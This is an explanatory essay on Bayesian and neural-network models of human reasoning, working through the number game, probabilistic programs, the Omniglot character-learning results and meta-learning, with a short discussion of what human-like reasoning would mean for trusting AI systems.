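# Bayesian and Neural Network Models of Human Reasoning, and What They Mean for Trust in AI

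## Two kinds of model and the question between them

Cognitive scientists study human reasoning partly by building computer models of it. A model takes in the same information as a person and produces a judgment that researchers can compare with the person's. Two families of model have dominated this work. A Bayesian model starts with degrees of belief in several hypotheses and revises them by a rule of probability theory as evidence arrives. A neural network consists of simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights that are adjusted by training. Psychologists call the study of the mind through such networks connectionism. The two families come from separate traditions, and their supporters have disagreed for decades about which explains thinking better.

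The "number game", devised by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum, shows where the two kinds of model differ. It is the first test case in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026). A hidden computer program produces numbers from 1 to 100, and the player sees a few of them and guesses what else the program might produce. After 60 alone, almost any guess is reasonable. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, the number 20 looks likely and 53 does not. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, the reverse is true.

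On a simple Bayesian account, the player had some possible rules in mind (even numbers, multiples of ten, everything in the fifties), and the four numbers shifted the player's belief heavily towards one of them. On a connectionist account, the player need not have considered any rule. Years of counting in tens and handling money have made some connections in the player's brain stronger than others, so 60, 80, 10 and 30 together activate whatever represents the other round numbers and barely activate whatever represents 53. On this account, "multiples of ten" is an onlooker's summary of the result. Both accounts predict the same guesses about 20 and 53, which is a large part of why the dispute has been hard to settle.

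### Bayes' rule

In the number game a hypothesis, written *h*, is a candidate rule, and the data, *d*, are the numbers seen so far. The prior, P(*h*), is the player's degree of belief in a rule before seeing any numbers. The likelihood, P(*d*|*h*), is the probability of getting those numbers if the rule were true. The posterior, P(*h*|*d*), is the degree of belief in the rule afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

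P(*h*|*d*) = P(*d*|*h*) × P(*h*) / Σ P(*d*|*h′*) × P(*h′*)

Belief in a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand multiplied by how strongly it predicted the evidence. The denominator is a sum over all the hypotheses, and it only makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a player considers only three rules, with priors made up for this example, and assumes that the program picks at random from the numbers its rule allows. Each number a rule allows then has a likelihood of 1/50 under "even numbers", 1/10 under "multiples of 10" and 1/100 under "any number". For four such numbers, the player raises the fraction to the fourth power.

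| Rule | Numbers allowed | Prior | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.0095 |
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.9902 |
| Any number | 100 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.0003 |

"Even numbers" starts out six times as plausible as "multiples of 10" and is still slightly ahead after the first number. Three more multiples of 10 almost rule it out, even though all four numbers are even. A program choosing from all the even numbers would be unlikely to produce four multiples of 10, so the hypothesis has a low likelihood.

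To predict whether a new number fits the hidden rule, the model averages the predictions of all the candidate rules, weighted by its belief in each. For 52, the resulting probability is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 after the first number and about 0.01 after the fourth. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive. Tenenbaum's own model does the same calculation with 5,084 hypotheses, some of which are mathematical rules and the rest intervals. Other Bayesian models use grammars or probabilistic programs (computer code containing random choices) as their hypotheses.

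A Bayesian model's prior contains its inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to prefer some conclusions over others that fit the data equally well. Anyone can read the prior, change it and run the model again.

### Neural networks

The basic design of a neural network has not changed since its origins, as Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, point out. One-way links join units that loosely imitate neurons, and every link has a weight. A unit multiplies the activity of each unit feeding into it by the weight of the link between them, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function *f* to get its own activity:

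activity of unit *j* = *f*( Σ weight from *i* to *j* × activity of unit *i* )

Training compares the network's output with the right answer and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For example, a single unit might have two inputs, both with activity 1, and weights of 0.2 and 0.1. If its output is the weighted total of its inputs, the output is 0.3. If the right answer is 1, the error is 0.7. Moving each weight by a tenth of the error makes the weights 0.27 and 0.17, and the next output is 0.44. After many such steps, the output comes close to 1. For networks with several layers, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it accordingly. The largest modern networks have trillions of weights.

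*Letting structure emerge* (McClelland, Botvinick and colleagues, 2010) describes a network that receives pairs of words such as "canary" and "can" and is trained to produce the valid completions "move", "grow", "fly" and "sing". Nobody gives it a classification of living things, but as its weights change, the activity patterns for plants separate from those for animals, and later the patterns for different kinds of animal separate from one another. In one run, dogs appeared in the training material more often than other animals, and for a while the network responded to a goat with "dog". McClelland and colleagues compare errors like this with the overgeneralizing that psychologists observe in children.

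A network has inductive biases too. They come from its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, and nobody has written them out as a list of beliefs. Researchers can reshape these biases, for instance by meta-learning, which trains the network on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Working out what the biases are from the trained weights is much harder.

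### Three questions in one

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would look like. The algorithmic level covers the steps the system goes through and the representations they work on. The implementation level covers the physical machinery, such as nerve cells or chips. Marr used bird flight as a comparison. Aerodynamics explains why wings give lift, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a particular animal flies.

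Griffiths and colleagues warn in the 2025 article that a type of mathematics does not by itself fix a level, although much of the literature assigns Bayesian models to the computational level and networks to the lower two. Bayes' rule can describe the ideal solution to the number game, or it can serve as a claim about procedure, that players actually list rules and score each one. The claim about procedure could be false even if the description of the ideal solution is correct.

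Asking which kind of model explains people better raises at least three questions: which model predicts what people will do, which correctly describes the problem they are solving, and which resembles the process they use to solve it.

Success on one of these is weak evidence about the others. Lake and colleagues trained a network to imitate Tenenbaum's Bayesian model of the number game, and the two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.997 on held-out sets of numbers, even though their internal mechanisms have almost nothing in common. If a person's guesses fitted one model, they would fit the other almost as well, so we could not tell from the guesses alone which mechanism the person used.

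People can also use two different mechanisms for the same problem. McClelland and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned how some events depended on others. When participants had ample time to make explicit predictions, they could use a story about causes to draw the inferences that probability theory recommends. When they had to respond very fast to events with the same statistics, they seemed to learn by something closer to gradual weight adjustment. The ideal solution is the same for both versions of the task, so analyzing it cannot explain the difference.

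### The exchange of 2010

In 2010 *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published two companion articles with opposing views. In *Probabilistic models of cognition*, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues argued that modellers should start with the problem the mind has to solve. They wrote that most of what minds do is induction, such as learning a word or a cause from evidence too limited to give a certain answer. They therefore proposed working out the ideal solution under various assumptions, seeing which assumptions reproduce human judgments, and then looking for the mechanism.

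Their main example is how people extend a property from some cases to others. When people were told that horses, cows and dolphins share a property and asked how likely it is that all mammals have it, a Bayesian model that arranges the animals in a family tree matched their answers better than one that places them as points in a two-dimensional space. The spatial model did better when the question was whether an artifact found near Houston, Durham and Orlando would turn up near all major American cities. The Bayesian framework allows both structures, so researchers can use the data to choose between them. On this view, connectionists give up that freedom by committing in advance to graded patterns of activity without explicit structure, and to slow learning from error.

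McClelland and colleagues argued that human thought gets its structure much as an anthill does. An anthill has elaborate passages, but no ant has a plan of them. The passages are a by-product of ants moving grains of dirt outwards when certain gases build up. Connectionists call this emergence. On this view, the hypotheses of a Bayesian model are approximate descriptions of the structure that emerges, sometimes helpful and often misleading. In a separate paper, McClelland (2010) traced the idea of emergence to an 1875 definition, under which an emergent result cannot be reduced to the sum or difference of the forces that produce it.

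Their best case is an error that infants of eight to ten months make. An experimenter hides a toy several times under one lid, and the baby retrieves it each time. The experimenter then hides it under a second lid and waits a few seconds before letting the baby reach, and the baby reaches for the first lid. The traditional explanation is that the infant does not yet believe that objects exist independently of its own actions, which a Bayesian could restate as a low prior on that hypothesis. The rival model contains no beliefs about objects, only a field of neuron-like units that represent directions of reaching and combine the sight of the hiding with the memory of earlier reaches. During the delay, the effect of seeing the toy hidden in the new location fades, so the memory of earlier reaches determines the direction. Experiments confirmed the model's predictions that babies would sometimes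 make the error with no toy hidden at all, and that a change of posture between the reaches would abolish it.

That is strong evidence against explaining this particular error by a missing belief. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian models, since McClelland and colleagues acknowledge that Bayesian modellers had not focused on the task, and no worked-out Bayesian model was shown to fail. The case does show how a description of the problem can be wrong from the start, which was the broader criticism. If children are not trying to select the correct grammar, calculating how they would do so optimally is irrelevant.

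Griffiths and colleagues accepted that any high-level description may be mistaken, but they saw more danger in committing to the wrong mechanism, because most networks imitate real neurons only crudely. A Bayesian model's assumptions are explicit, so a modeller can find a bad one and replace it. Griffiths and colleagues called networks opaque by comparison. McClelland and colleagues rejected the label "bottom-up" and said they cared equally about function, procedure and machinery.

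Part of the disagreement was about how quickly people reorganize their concepts. Griffiths and colleagues imagined a child who thinks dolphins are fish, hears from an adult that they are mammals, and immediately revises a whole set of inferences. McClelland and colleagues replied that people can memorize such a fact quickly, but that deep reorganization of concepts takes years. Neither article cites an experiment on this point. Griffiths and colleagues also claimed that a network could not easily reconfigure itself in response to a sentence. That claim now looks wrong for networks in general, because large language models can pick up new tasks from a few examples in their input without any change to their weights.

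### Are the two complementary?

By 2024 Bayesian modellers were arguing that the two approaches are complementary because they address different levels of explanation. A Bayesian model describes the problem and its ideal solution, while a neural network shows how a physical system might approximate that solution. On this view, the success of large networks does not undermine Bayesian models, which might even help researchers interpret networks too complicated to understand from their weights.

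In 2010, Griffiths and colleagues had already pointed out that training an ordinary neural network can be described as Bayesian inference. Each setting of the weights is a hypothesis, the error corresponds to the negative log likelihood, and the prior either treats all weights alike or favours small ones. Backpropagation then moves the weights towards at least a local peak of the posterior, without listing hypotheses or applying Bayes' rule. A mind could likewise approximate Bayesian inference without any internal process that resembles it.

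Griffiths and colleagues, who include prominent Bayesian modellers, go further in the connectionists' direction in their 2025 article. Researchers used to treat the ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new ones and learn quickly as evidence that the mind works by manipulating symbols. Modern networks do all of these to a considerable degree, so the behaviour no longer supports that conclusion. Symbols and rules are still useful for describing the problem that the mind solves. Griffiths and colleagues also concede that these networks learned from material that symbolic systems had generated, such as language, computer code and mathematics, and that clear gaps between networks and people remain. The networks therefore show that a network can behave in these ways, but leave open how a child comes to do so.

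A connectionist can reject this settlement, and McClelland and colleagues had in effect already done so. They wrote that the two frameworks are "far from being functionally equivalent or simply different levels of description". If people playing the number game are not choosing among rules, a model that defines the task as choosing among rules misdescribes the problem, and pairing that model with a realistic network does not correct the mistake.

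The levels are also not fully independent. A working paper by Marr (1976), *From computational theory to psychology and neurophysiology*, listed four levels and called them nearly independent. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) asked whether the levels are really independent and answered "Not really", because the choice of algorithm depends on the hardware as well as the task. He still held that the task alone determines the computational theory, which McClelland and colleagues deny. Biological vision had to evolve from whatever came before it and work in real time, so on their view the machinery helped determine which problem vision solves.

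Critics also complain that nothing can count against the Bayesian model if matching judgments count in its favour and modellers blame every mismatch on an imperfect underlying mechanism. The complaint is fair, but modellers can address it by fixing the prior beforehand, predicting what errors a limited mechanism should produce, and testing both on new data. Without that work, the claim that the two kinds of model are complementary establishes only that both could be true of the same mind. Researchers have to find out task by task whether both are.

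The dispute matters for AI because people may find it easier to predict, teach and inspect a system that reasons as they do, though this hypothesis still needs testing. Each of these activities depends on a different one of the three questions. To predict what a system will do, a user mainly needs it to behave as people do. To teach it by choosing examples, a user needs it to generalize from them as a person would, which depends on its interpreting the problem the same way and having similar inductive biases. To recognise its reasoning on inspection, a user also needs the mechanism to be familiar, and the imitation network in the number game shows that matching human answers does little to guarantee this. Resemblance to people would not be enough to justify trust, because a system could also copy human mistakes faithfully, which would make it predictable but still unreliable.

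## How a Bayesian program model draws conclusions from a few examples

A Bayesian model can reach a firm conclusion from four numbers because it accounts for how many other numbers each rule would have allowed. Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* treats each rule in the number game as a set of numbers, *h*. If the set has |*h*| members, *n* examples drawn from it at random have a likelihood of (1/|*h*|)ⁿ. If any example falls outside the set, the likelihood is zero.

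### The number game by hand

After the single example 60, the likelihoods of "multiples of 10" and "even numbers" are 1/10 and 1/50, a ratio of 5 to 1. After 60, 80, 10 and 30, they are 1/10,000 and 1/6,250,000, a ratio of 625 to 1. When two sets both fit the examples, the smaller one has the higher likelihood, and the ratio between the likelihoods grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

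The principle depends on how the examples are chosen. Suppose someone instead chose numbers between 1 and 100 and the program only reported whether each one fitted. Both rules would then guarantee a "yes" to 60, so the ratio would stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many round numbers the person tried.

For a new number *y* and the examples *X*, the posterior predictive is:

P(*y* fits | *X*) = Σ P(*y* fits | *h*) × P(*h* | *X*)

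The first term in the sum is 1 if *y* belongs to the set and 0 if it does not, so the prediction is simply the total belief in the rules that allow *y*. Take a player who considers four rules, with priors invented for the example:

| Rule | Numbers allowed | Prior | Posterior after 60 | Posterior after 60, 80, 10, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of 10 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.536 | 0.9398 |
| Multiples of 5 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.268 | 0.0587 |
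| Even numbers | 50 | 0.30 | 0.107 | 0.0015 |
| 51 to 70 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.089 | 0 |

After 60 alone, prior times likelihood is 0.030, 0.015, 0.006 and 0.005 for the four rules. Dividing each by their sum, 0.056, gives the posteriors. The number 65 is a multiple of 5 and lies between 51 and 70, so adding the posteriors of those two rules gives its probability of fitting, 0.268 + 0.089, or about 0.36. After all four examples, that probability falls to 0.06. The four numbers all fit "multiples of 5", but that rule becomes less probable because it would often have produced a number ending in 5, and none appeared.

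No simple mathematical rule covers the examples 60, 52, 57 and 55, so the candidates are intervals of similar size. The interval from 52 to 60 has nine members and the one from 51 to 61 has eleven, so four examples favor the smaller interval by only 2.2 to 1. Probability remains spread over many overlapping intervals, and the predicted probability that another number belongs with the examples falls gradually with its distance from them.

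Tenenbaum compared the model with ratings from eight people, who saw one example or four and judged how likely each of 30 test numbers was to fit. After a single example, they rated most test numbers about equally, but slightly higher if they were similar to the example. After four round numbers, their ratings were close to 0 or 1. After 60, 52, 57 and 55, they gave lower ratings to numbers farther from the examples. The model divided half the prior equally among the mathematical rules and spread the other half over the intervals, giving more weight to lengths around 10.

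The model's predictions accounted for 91% of the variation in the average ratings. Tenenbaum also tested two simpler versions. One ignored the sizes of the sets and accounted for 74%. Its predictions were good after one example but did not become sharper after four. The other kept the size principle but used only the smallest set that fitted the examples. It accounted for 47%, because its predictions were far too confident after one example. People's judgments seem to follow rules in some cases and similarity in others, and the full model produces both patterns with a single calculation.

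However, the sample was only eight people, and Tenenbaum chose the hypotheses by hand and treated two settings of the prior as adjustable. A second experiment makes it less likely that the result holds only for numbers. People saw one or three pictures labelled with an invented word, such as three dalmatians called "blickets", and then picked out other blickets. The full model accounted for 98% of the variation, compared with 83% and 76% for the cut-down versions.

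### Where the hypotheses come from

A handwritten list can never include every rule a person might think of. Many modellers therefore generate the hypotheses with a grammar, a small set of instructions for building rules out of parts. If each instruction has a probability, the grammar also gives each rule a prior probability.

Suppose a grammar builds a condition in one of three ways. It has a 1/2 chance of choosing one of ten equally likely basic conditions, such as "is a power of two" or "is 4", a 1/4 chance of putting "not" in front of another condition, and a 1/4 chance of joining two conditions with "and". The prior of "is a power of two" is 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20. The prior of "is a power of two and not 4" is 1/4 × 1/20 × 1/4 × 1/20 = 1/6,400. Adding the exception makes the rule 320 times less probable because each extra step multiplies the prior by a number below one.

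Likelihood alone would often favor absurd rules. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" has about five times the likelihood of "powers of two", because it allows four numbers rather than six (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). Nobody guesses it, and in the grammar its two exceptions lower its prior probability by a factor of about 100,000, which easily outweighs the gain in likelihood.

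Parab (2026), in *Towards a universal language of concepts*, connects this preference for short expressions with Occam's razor, the principle that the best hypothesis is the simplest one that explains the data. But the length of an expression depends on the vocabulary. "Multiple of 10" is short if the grammar has it as a basic condition and long if the grammar has to build it from addition. Parab points out that researchers do not know which concepts a mind starts with and which it learns, and a modeller who chooses a vocabulary is making a claim about this.

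### Concepts as programs

The rules so far only sort numbers by whether they fit. A probabilistic program describes how the data could have arisen, and the same program can be used to answer many different questions. *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, illustrates this with a tug-of-war. The program draws each player's strength from a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and that strength stays the same across matches. In any match, each player has a 10% chance of being lazy and pulling at half strength. The team with the larger total pull wins.

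To estimate Bob's strength, given that he and Mary beat Sue and Bill, a computer can run the program many times, discard the runs in which Bob's team loses, and average his strength in the rest. The result is about 11, slightly above the population mean. If Bob and two team-mates beat a team of six, it is about 13. The program's few definitions cover any number of players and matches, so nobody had to write a rule about team sizes. A model with a fixed list of variables would need a new version for each line-up.

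In an experiment that Goodman and colleagues describe, people saw the results of small ping-pong tournaments and judged how strong one player was. Across 20 patterns of results, the model's estimates correlated with people's average judgments at 0.98. In a second experiment, a commentator also revealed that a player had been lazy in a particular match, and the correlation was 0.97. The close match was not a result of averaging, since the median correlation with individual participants was 0.92 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second.

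The experimenters had told participants that strength stays fixed and that any player may occasionally underperform, as the program assumes. The result is therefore good evidence that people can combine such assumptions with new data largely in line with probability theory, but weaker evidence that they would have made the same assumptions unprompted. Goodman and colleagues also mention that people and the model start to diverge on some other questions, but do not list those questions.

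They also propose, more broadly, that human concepts are programs of this kind. On this view, the concepts of strength, laziness and winning are functions containing random choices, and thinking means combining such functions and inferring what probably follows. The proposal keeps the older idea that thought has a language whose parts people can recombine without limit, and adds probability to account for graded, uncertain judgments, which a purely logical language handles badly. Researchers have since applied it to simulating physical scenes, among other things.

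The programming language that Goodman and colleagues use can express any probability distribution that a computer can calculate. It can therefore represent grammars, causal networks and much else, but it rules out almost nothing. An experiment can refute the tug-of-war program, but it could hardly refute the broader claim that some program describes how people judge tug-of-war.

### Why the calculation needs short cuts

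For the number game, a computer can calculate the sum in Bayes' rule in an instant, but a grammar that can always add another "and" generates infinitely many rules. Limiting their length can still leave a very large number of possibilities. For example, a library of only 100 pen movements allows a trillion sequences of six, not counting the choices of each movement's size and starting point.

The method in the tug-of-war example, called rejection sampling, avoids the sum by guessing and checking. For the player with four rules, the computer would draw a rule according to the priors, draw a number from that rule, and keep the run if the number was 60. It would keep about one run in 18, and 54% of those would have used "multiples of 10", which is the correct posterior. If it had to reproduce 60, 80, 10 and 30 in order, it would keep only about one run in 31,000. For a picture with thousands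 of dots, the method would take far too long to be practical.

Another method, Metropolis-Hastings sampling, repeatedly proposes a switch from the current hypothesis to a new one and compares their scores, each of which is prior times likelihood. The sampler always accepts a switch to a higher score, and accepts a switch to a lower score with a probability equal to the new score divided by the old one. After the four round numbers, "multiples of 5" scores a sixteenth as much as "multiples of 10", so the sampler accepts a switch from "multiples of 10" to "multiples of 5" one time in 16 and always accepts the switch back. If it proposes the two switches equally often, it eventually spends 16 times as long on "multiples of 10". This matches the ratio of the posteriors in the table, but the sampler doesn't need to compute the total score of all the hypotheses.

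Such a sampler can still take a long time to find a good hypothesis in a large space, so modellers often add a fast method for suggesting candidates, such as a trained neural network or, more recently, a language model.

### Handwritten characters

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum published the best-known test of learning a program from a single example in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (2015). They collected drawings of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, a dataset called Omniglot. Their model treats a character as a program for drawing it. To create a character, the model chooses the number of strokes, builds each stroke from a library of small pen movements, and connects the strokes (for instance, by starting one at the end of another). To draw an example, it runs the program with some random variation in the movements, shifts and stretches the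 result, and renders it as an image.

If ψ is the program for a character, θ one particular drawing of it in pen movements, and *I* the resulting image, the probability of all three is

P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(*I* | θ)

The prior, P(ψ), makes some ways of drawing more likely than others. The model learned these probabilities from images and recordings of pen movements for characters in 30 alphabets; Lake and colleagues did not set them by hand. The tests used only images of characters from other alphabets.

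Given an image of a new character, a fast procedure traces the lines and generates several candidate programs, each describing a way someone might have drawn them. The model refines the most promising programs and keeps a handful to approximate the full posterior. To determine whether a second image shows the same character, it adjusts each program to fit the second image and calculates how probable that image is given the first. This is again a posterior predictive probability, now for an image instead of a number.

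In the main test, people and models saw one image of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 from its alphabet. The error rate was 4.5% for the 40 human participants, 3.3% for the program model, and 8.0%, 13.5% and 34.8% for three neural networks of the time. Guessing would give an error rate of 95%. The difference between people and the program model means little, because the participants answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. The program model's error rate rose to 14.0% when Lake and colleagues stopped it from building characters out of several strokes, and to 11.0% when they removed what it had learned about how drawings of a character vary.

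The same model could also draw new examples of a character. Judges saw nine examples drawn by people beside nine drawn by the model and tried to pick out the model's. They were right 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance. With films of the drawing process, judges were right 59% of the time, so the model's stroke order and direction were somewhat less humanlike than its finished drawings.

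When people and the model each invented new characters in the style of an alphabet, judges correctly identified which were the model's 49% of the time. That average is misleading, because 8 of the 35 judges were reliably above chance and 10 were reliably below it. The judges below chance could evidently tell the two sets of drawings apart but mistook the model's for the human ones. The model's characters were plausible enough to pass as human, though not always indistinguishable from people's.

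Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the model has no explicit knowledge of symmetry or parallel lines, and that they built in the idea that characters come from pen strokes. The program model learned from both images and pen recordings, while the networks learned only from images. Its advantage shows that knowing how people produce characters helps greatly, but a network given the same information might also have succeeded.

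### Later networks on the same test

Researchers soon reported much better scores for networks on Omniglot, partly because they had changed the task. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) explain in *The Omniglot challenge* that many tests mixed characters from different alphabets, which are easier to tell apart, and enlarged the training set by counting rotated characters as new ones. A network that used meta-learning had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions, compared with 13.7% on the original task. Lake and colleagues also examined how well the models performed when trained on only five alphabets, which is closer to most people's experience.

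Two years later, *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) presented a network that compares two images part by part, and tested it on the original task.

| Model | Errors after 30 alphabets | Errors after 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | not applicable |
| Program model (2015) | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Standard image network (2015) | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Meta-learning network (retested 2019) | 13.7% | 30.1% |
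| Part-matching network (2021) | 2.5% | 21% |
| Part-matching network with rotated characters (2021) | 1.75% | 4.9% |

When trained on 30 alphabets, the 2021 network did better than both people and the program model. Polis and Ilin also report a perfect score on an easier version of the task, in which the network matched 20 images to 20 characters at once and could use elimination. With five alphabets and no rotated characters, the program model kept a large lead. Adding rotated characters removed most of that lead, although Lake and colleagues had objected in 2019 that such additions give a network far more alphabets than any person learns.

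*OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) justified a harder dataset by pointing out that recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot. However, recognition was only one of the five tasks in the original challenge, and the networks in the table cannot draw. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested networks that can draw, scoring their new examples on how recognizable and how varied they were. Some networks came close to people on both measures. *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) found the closest match in diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise.

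These results show that networks can learn a character from one example, contrary to expectation. It is still fair to ask how much earlier experience they need, and whether one network can recognize a character, draw it, break it into strokes and invent others like it, as the program model did in 2015.

### Objections to Bayesian models

A modeller can choose a prior to fit any single judgment, as critics have long complained, but it is much harder to find one prior that fits many judgments at once. Suppose a player were undecided between "even numbers" and "multiples of 10" after seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30. A modeller could reproduce that by making "even numbers" 625 times as probable as "multiples of 10" beforehand. But with the same prior, "even numbers" would still be ahead by 125 to 1 after 60 alone, and the model would be almost certain that 52 fits. Tenenbaum's participants were far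 less sure after one number.

Modellers can also take the prior from data other than the judgments they want to explain. They have measured how long cakes take to bake and how much films earn, and compared people's predictions with the actual distributions. The character model learned its probabilities from alphabets that did not appear in the tests. This is a good answer to the objection about a model's probabilities but a weaker one about its structure, because someone still decided that characters consist of strokes and that the number game is about multiples and intervals. The objection is strongest when one person chooses the hypotheses, adjusts the prior and reports the fit on the same small set of data.

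A related worry is that modellers report only the tasks on which their models succeed. If so, a collection of excellent fits is weak evidence of how often people reason this way. Defenders reply that a Bayesian model is a tool for finding out what people assume, and that it can be useful even if people are not ideal reasoners in general. That is reasonable, but defending the models this way means giving up the claim that their successes are typical. To judge that claim, readers would need to see the disagreements that Goodman and colleagues mention but do not list. The character study does better, because one model was tested on five tasks and the 59% result appears beside the 49% one. A stronger remedy is to choose the tasks before anyone knows which model will do well.

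The third complaint is that people often violate probability theory. Experiments in the 1960s found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with. Revising too little gives the prior too much weight, and neglecting base rates gives it too little, so no single adjustment to the model explains both errors.

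Bayesian modellers reply that those experiments asked for explicit probability estimates, whereas their models mostly concern judgments such as what a word means or whether one thing causes another. They also argue that a mind with limited time might approximate the ideal calculation by sampling. Suppose the evidence makes one answer 70% probable and its rival 30%. An ideal reasoner always gives the first answer and is right 70% of the time. Someone who draws a single sample from the posterior gives the first answer 70% of the time and is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). People often do spread their answers this way. Drawing three samples and going with the majority would raise accuracy only to 61%, so one quick sample may be the sensible choice for someone with many decisions to make.

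Sampling explains inconsistent answers better than it explains biased ones. Single samples from the right posterior scatter around the correct probability, so their errors cancel out over many people, but a steady neglect of base rates would remain. Explaining that neglect needs a further assumption about where the sampling starts or what it leaves out. The number of samples is another adjustable setting, which a modeller could test by checking whether the same people move towards the ideal answer when they have more time.

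## How a neural network learns to draw conclusions from a few examples

A sampler starts from scratch with every new problem. A neural network can instead do most of the computation beforehand, by training on many similar problems, so that a new one takes only a single quick calculation.

Ordinary training does not give a network the ability to draw conclusions from a few examples. Each error moves the weights only slightly, because a large change to suit one example would spoil what the network had learned from others. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes the amount of data this requires as implausibly large for a model of natural behaviour, and attributes it to the networks' weak inductive biases. During in-context learning, by contrast, the weights stay fixed. The examples are part of the input, along with the question, and they influence the answer only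 through the activity they cause in the network's units. A network that receives 60, 80, 10 and 30 could immediately rate 20 as likely and 53 as unlikely.

This works only if the weights already make good use of examples. Meta-learning is a way of finding such weights.

### Training on many small tasks

For the number game, a researcher could run this loop:

1. Draw a rule at random according to the prior, such as "multiples of 10".
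2. Draw one or more numbers that the rule allows, such as 60, and give them to the network as study examples.
3. Ask about another number, such as 65, and record the probability the network gives to its fitting the rule.
4. Compare that probability with the right answer (65 does not fit) and adjust the weights slightly by backpropagation.
5. Start again with a new rule.

The network cannot reduce its error by memorizing whether 65 fits, because the answer changes with the rule. Only the study examples carry information about the current rule, so training shifts the weights toward using them. This training is as slow as any other and may take many thousands of rounds. The researcher then freezes the weights, and the network handles new tasks through its activity alone.

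Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, list several things a researcher can meta-learn. The loop above produces a complete learning procedure. Another method finds only good starting weights, and the network then learns each new task by adjusting its weights in the ordinary way. Of the methods they list, they think only training a complete procedure leads to learning that is optimal by Bayesian standards.

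### Why the trained network can behave like a Bayesian

Researchers usually measure the error with the log-loss, which pushes the network towards Bayesian answers even though nobody applies Bayes' rule in this loop or tells the network the posterior. The log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. If that probability was 0.9, the loss is 0.11, and if it was 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

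Consider again the player with four possible rules (multiples of 10, multiples of 5, even numbers, and 51 to 70), who gave 65 a probability of 0.36 of fitting after seeing 60. If a researcher draws rules from that player's prior and shows one example per round, the example will be 60 in about one round in 18. In 36% of those rounds, 65 will fit. The network has the same input every time, so it has to give the same probability, *q*, every time. Its average loss is

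−0.36 × ln *q* − 0.64 × ln(1 − *q*)

This comes to 0.90 if *q* is 0.1, 0.69 if *q* is 0.5, and 0.65 if *q* is 0.36. The slope of the curve, −0.36/*q* + 0.64/(1 − *q*), is zero only at 0.36, so every other answer gives a higher value.

The general argument has the same form. Let *X* be the study examples, *y* the correct answer and *q*(*y*|*X*) the probability the network gives it. The average loss over all tasks is

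Σ P(*X*) × Σ P(*y*|*X*) × [−log *q*(*y*|*X*)]

where the outer sum runs over sets of examples and the inner one over answers. For any one set of examples, write *p* for the true probability P(*y*|*X*). Using *q* instead of *p* adds Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) to the loss. A natural logarithm, log *x*, is never greater than *x* − 1, so Σ *p* log(*q*/*p*) is at most Σ *p*(*q*/*p* − 1) = Σ *q* − Σ *p* = 0. The added loss therefore cannot be negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p* for every answer. Since the tasks came from the prior, P(*y*|*X*) is the posterior predictive.

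Binz and colleagues credit the underlying theorem to a 1975 proof. They illustrate it with a biologist who has found three insects of a new species, measuring 16, 12 and 15 cm. Across species, mean lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Bayes' rule gives a predicted length of about 13.8 cm for the next insect, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 cm. The prediction lies between the average of the three insects, 14.3 cm, and the average for all species.

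A recurrent network takes in items one at a time and carries its activity forward from each to the next. Binz and colleagues trained one on insects from simulated species, and its predictions came to closely resemble the exact Bayesian ones. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that such a network can do this because its activity keeps track of the statistics that matter for the current task. For the insects, a count and a running average would be enough.

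### What the derivation needs

The network must have enough capacity to give the right answer to every input. This is seldom a problem in principle, because a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function. Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, in *Bayesian models and neural networks*, show that in simple cases a single unit can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Suppose two classes of objects are equally common, and 80% of the first class and 20% of the second have a certain feature. A unit with a weight of 2.77 on the feature, a constant of −1.39 and a standard S-shaped output function gives the posterior probability of the first class, which is 0.8 when the feature is present and 0.2 when it is absent.

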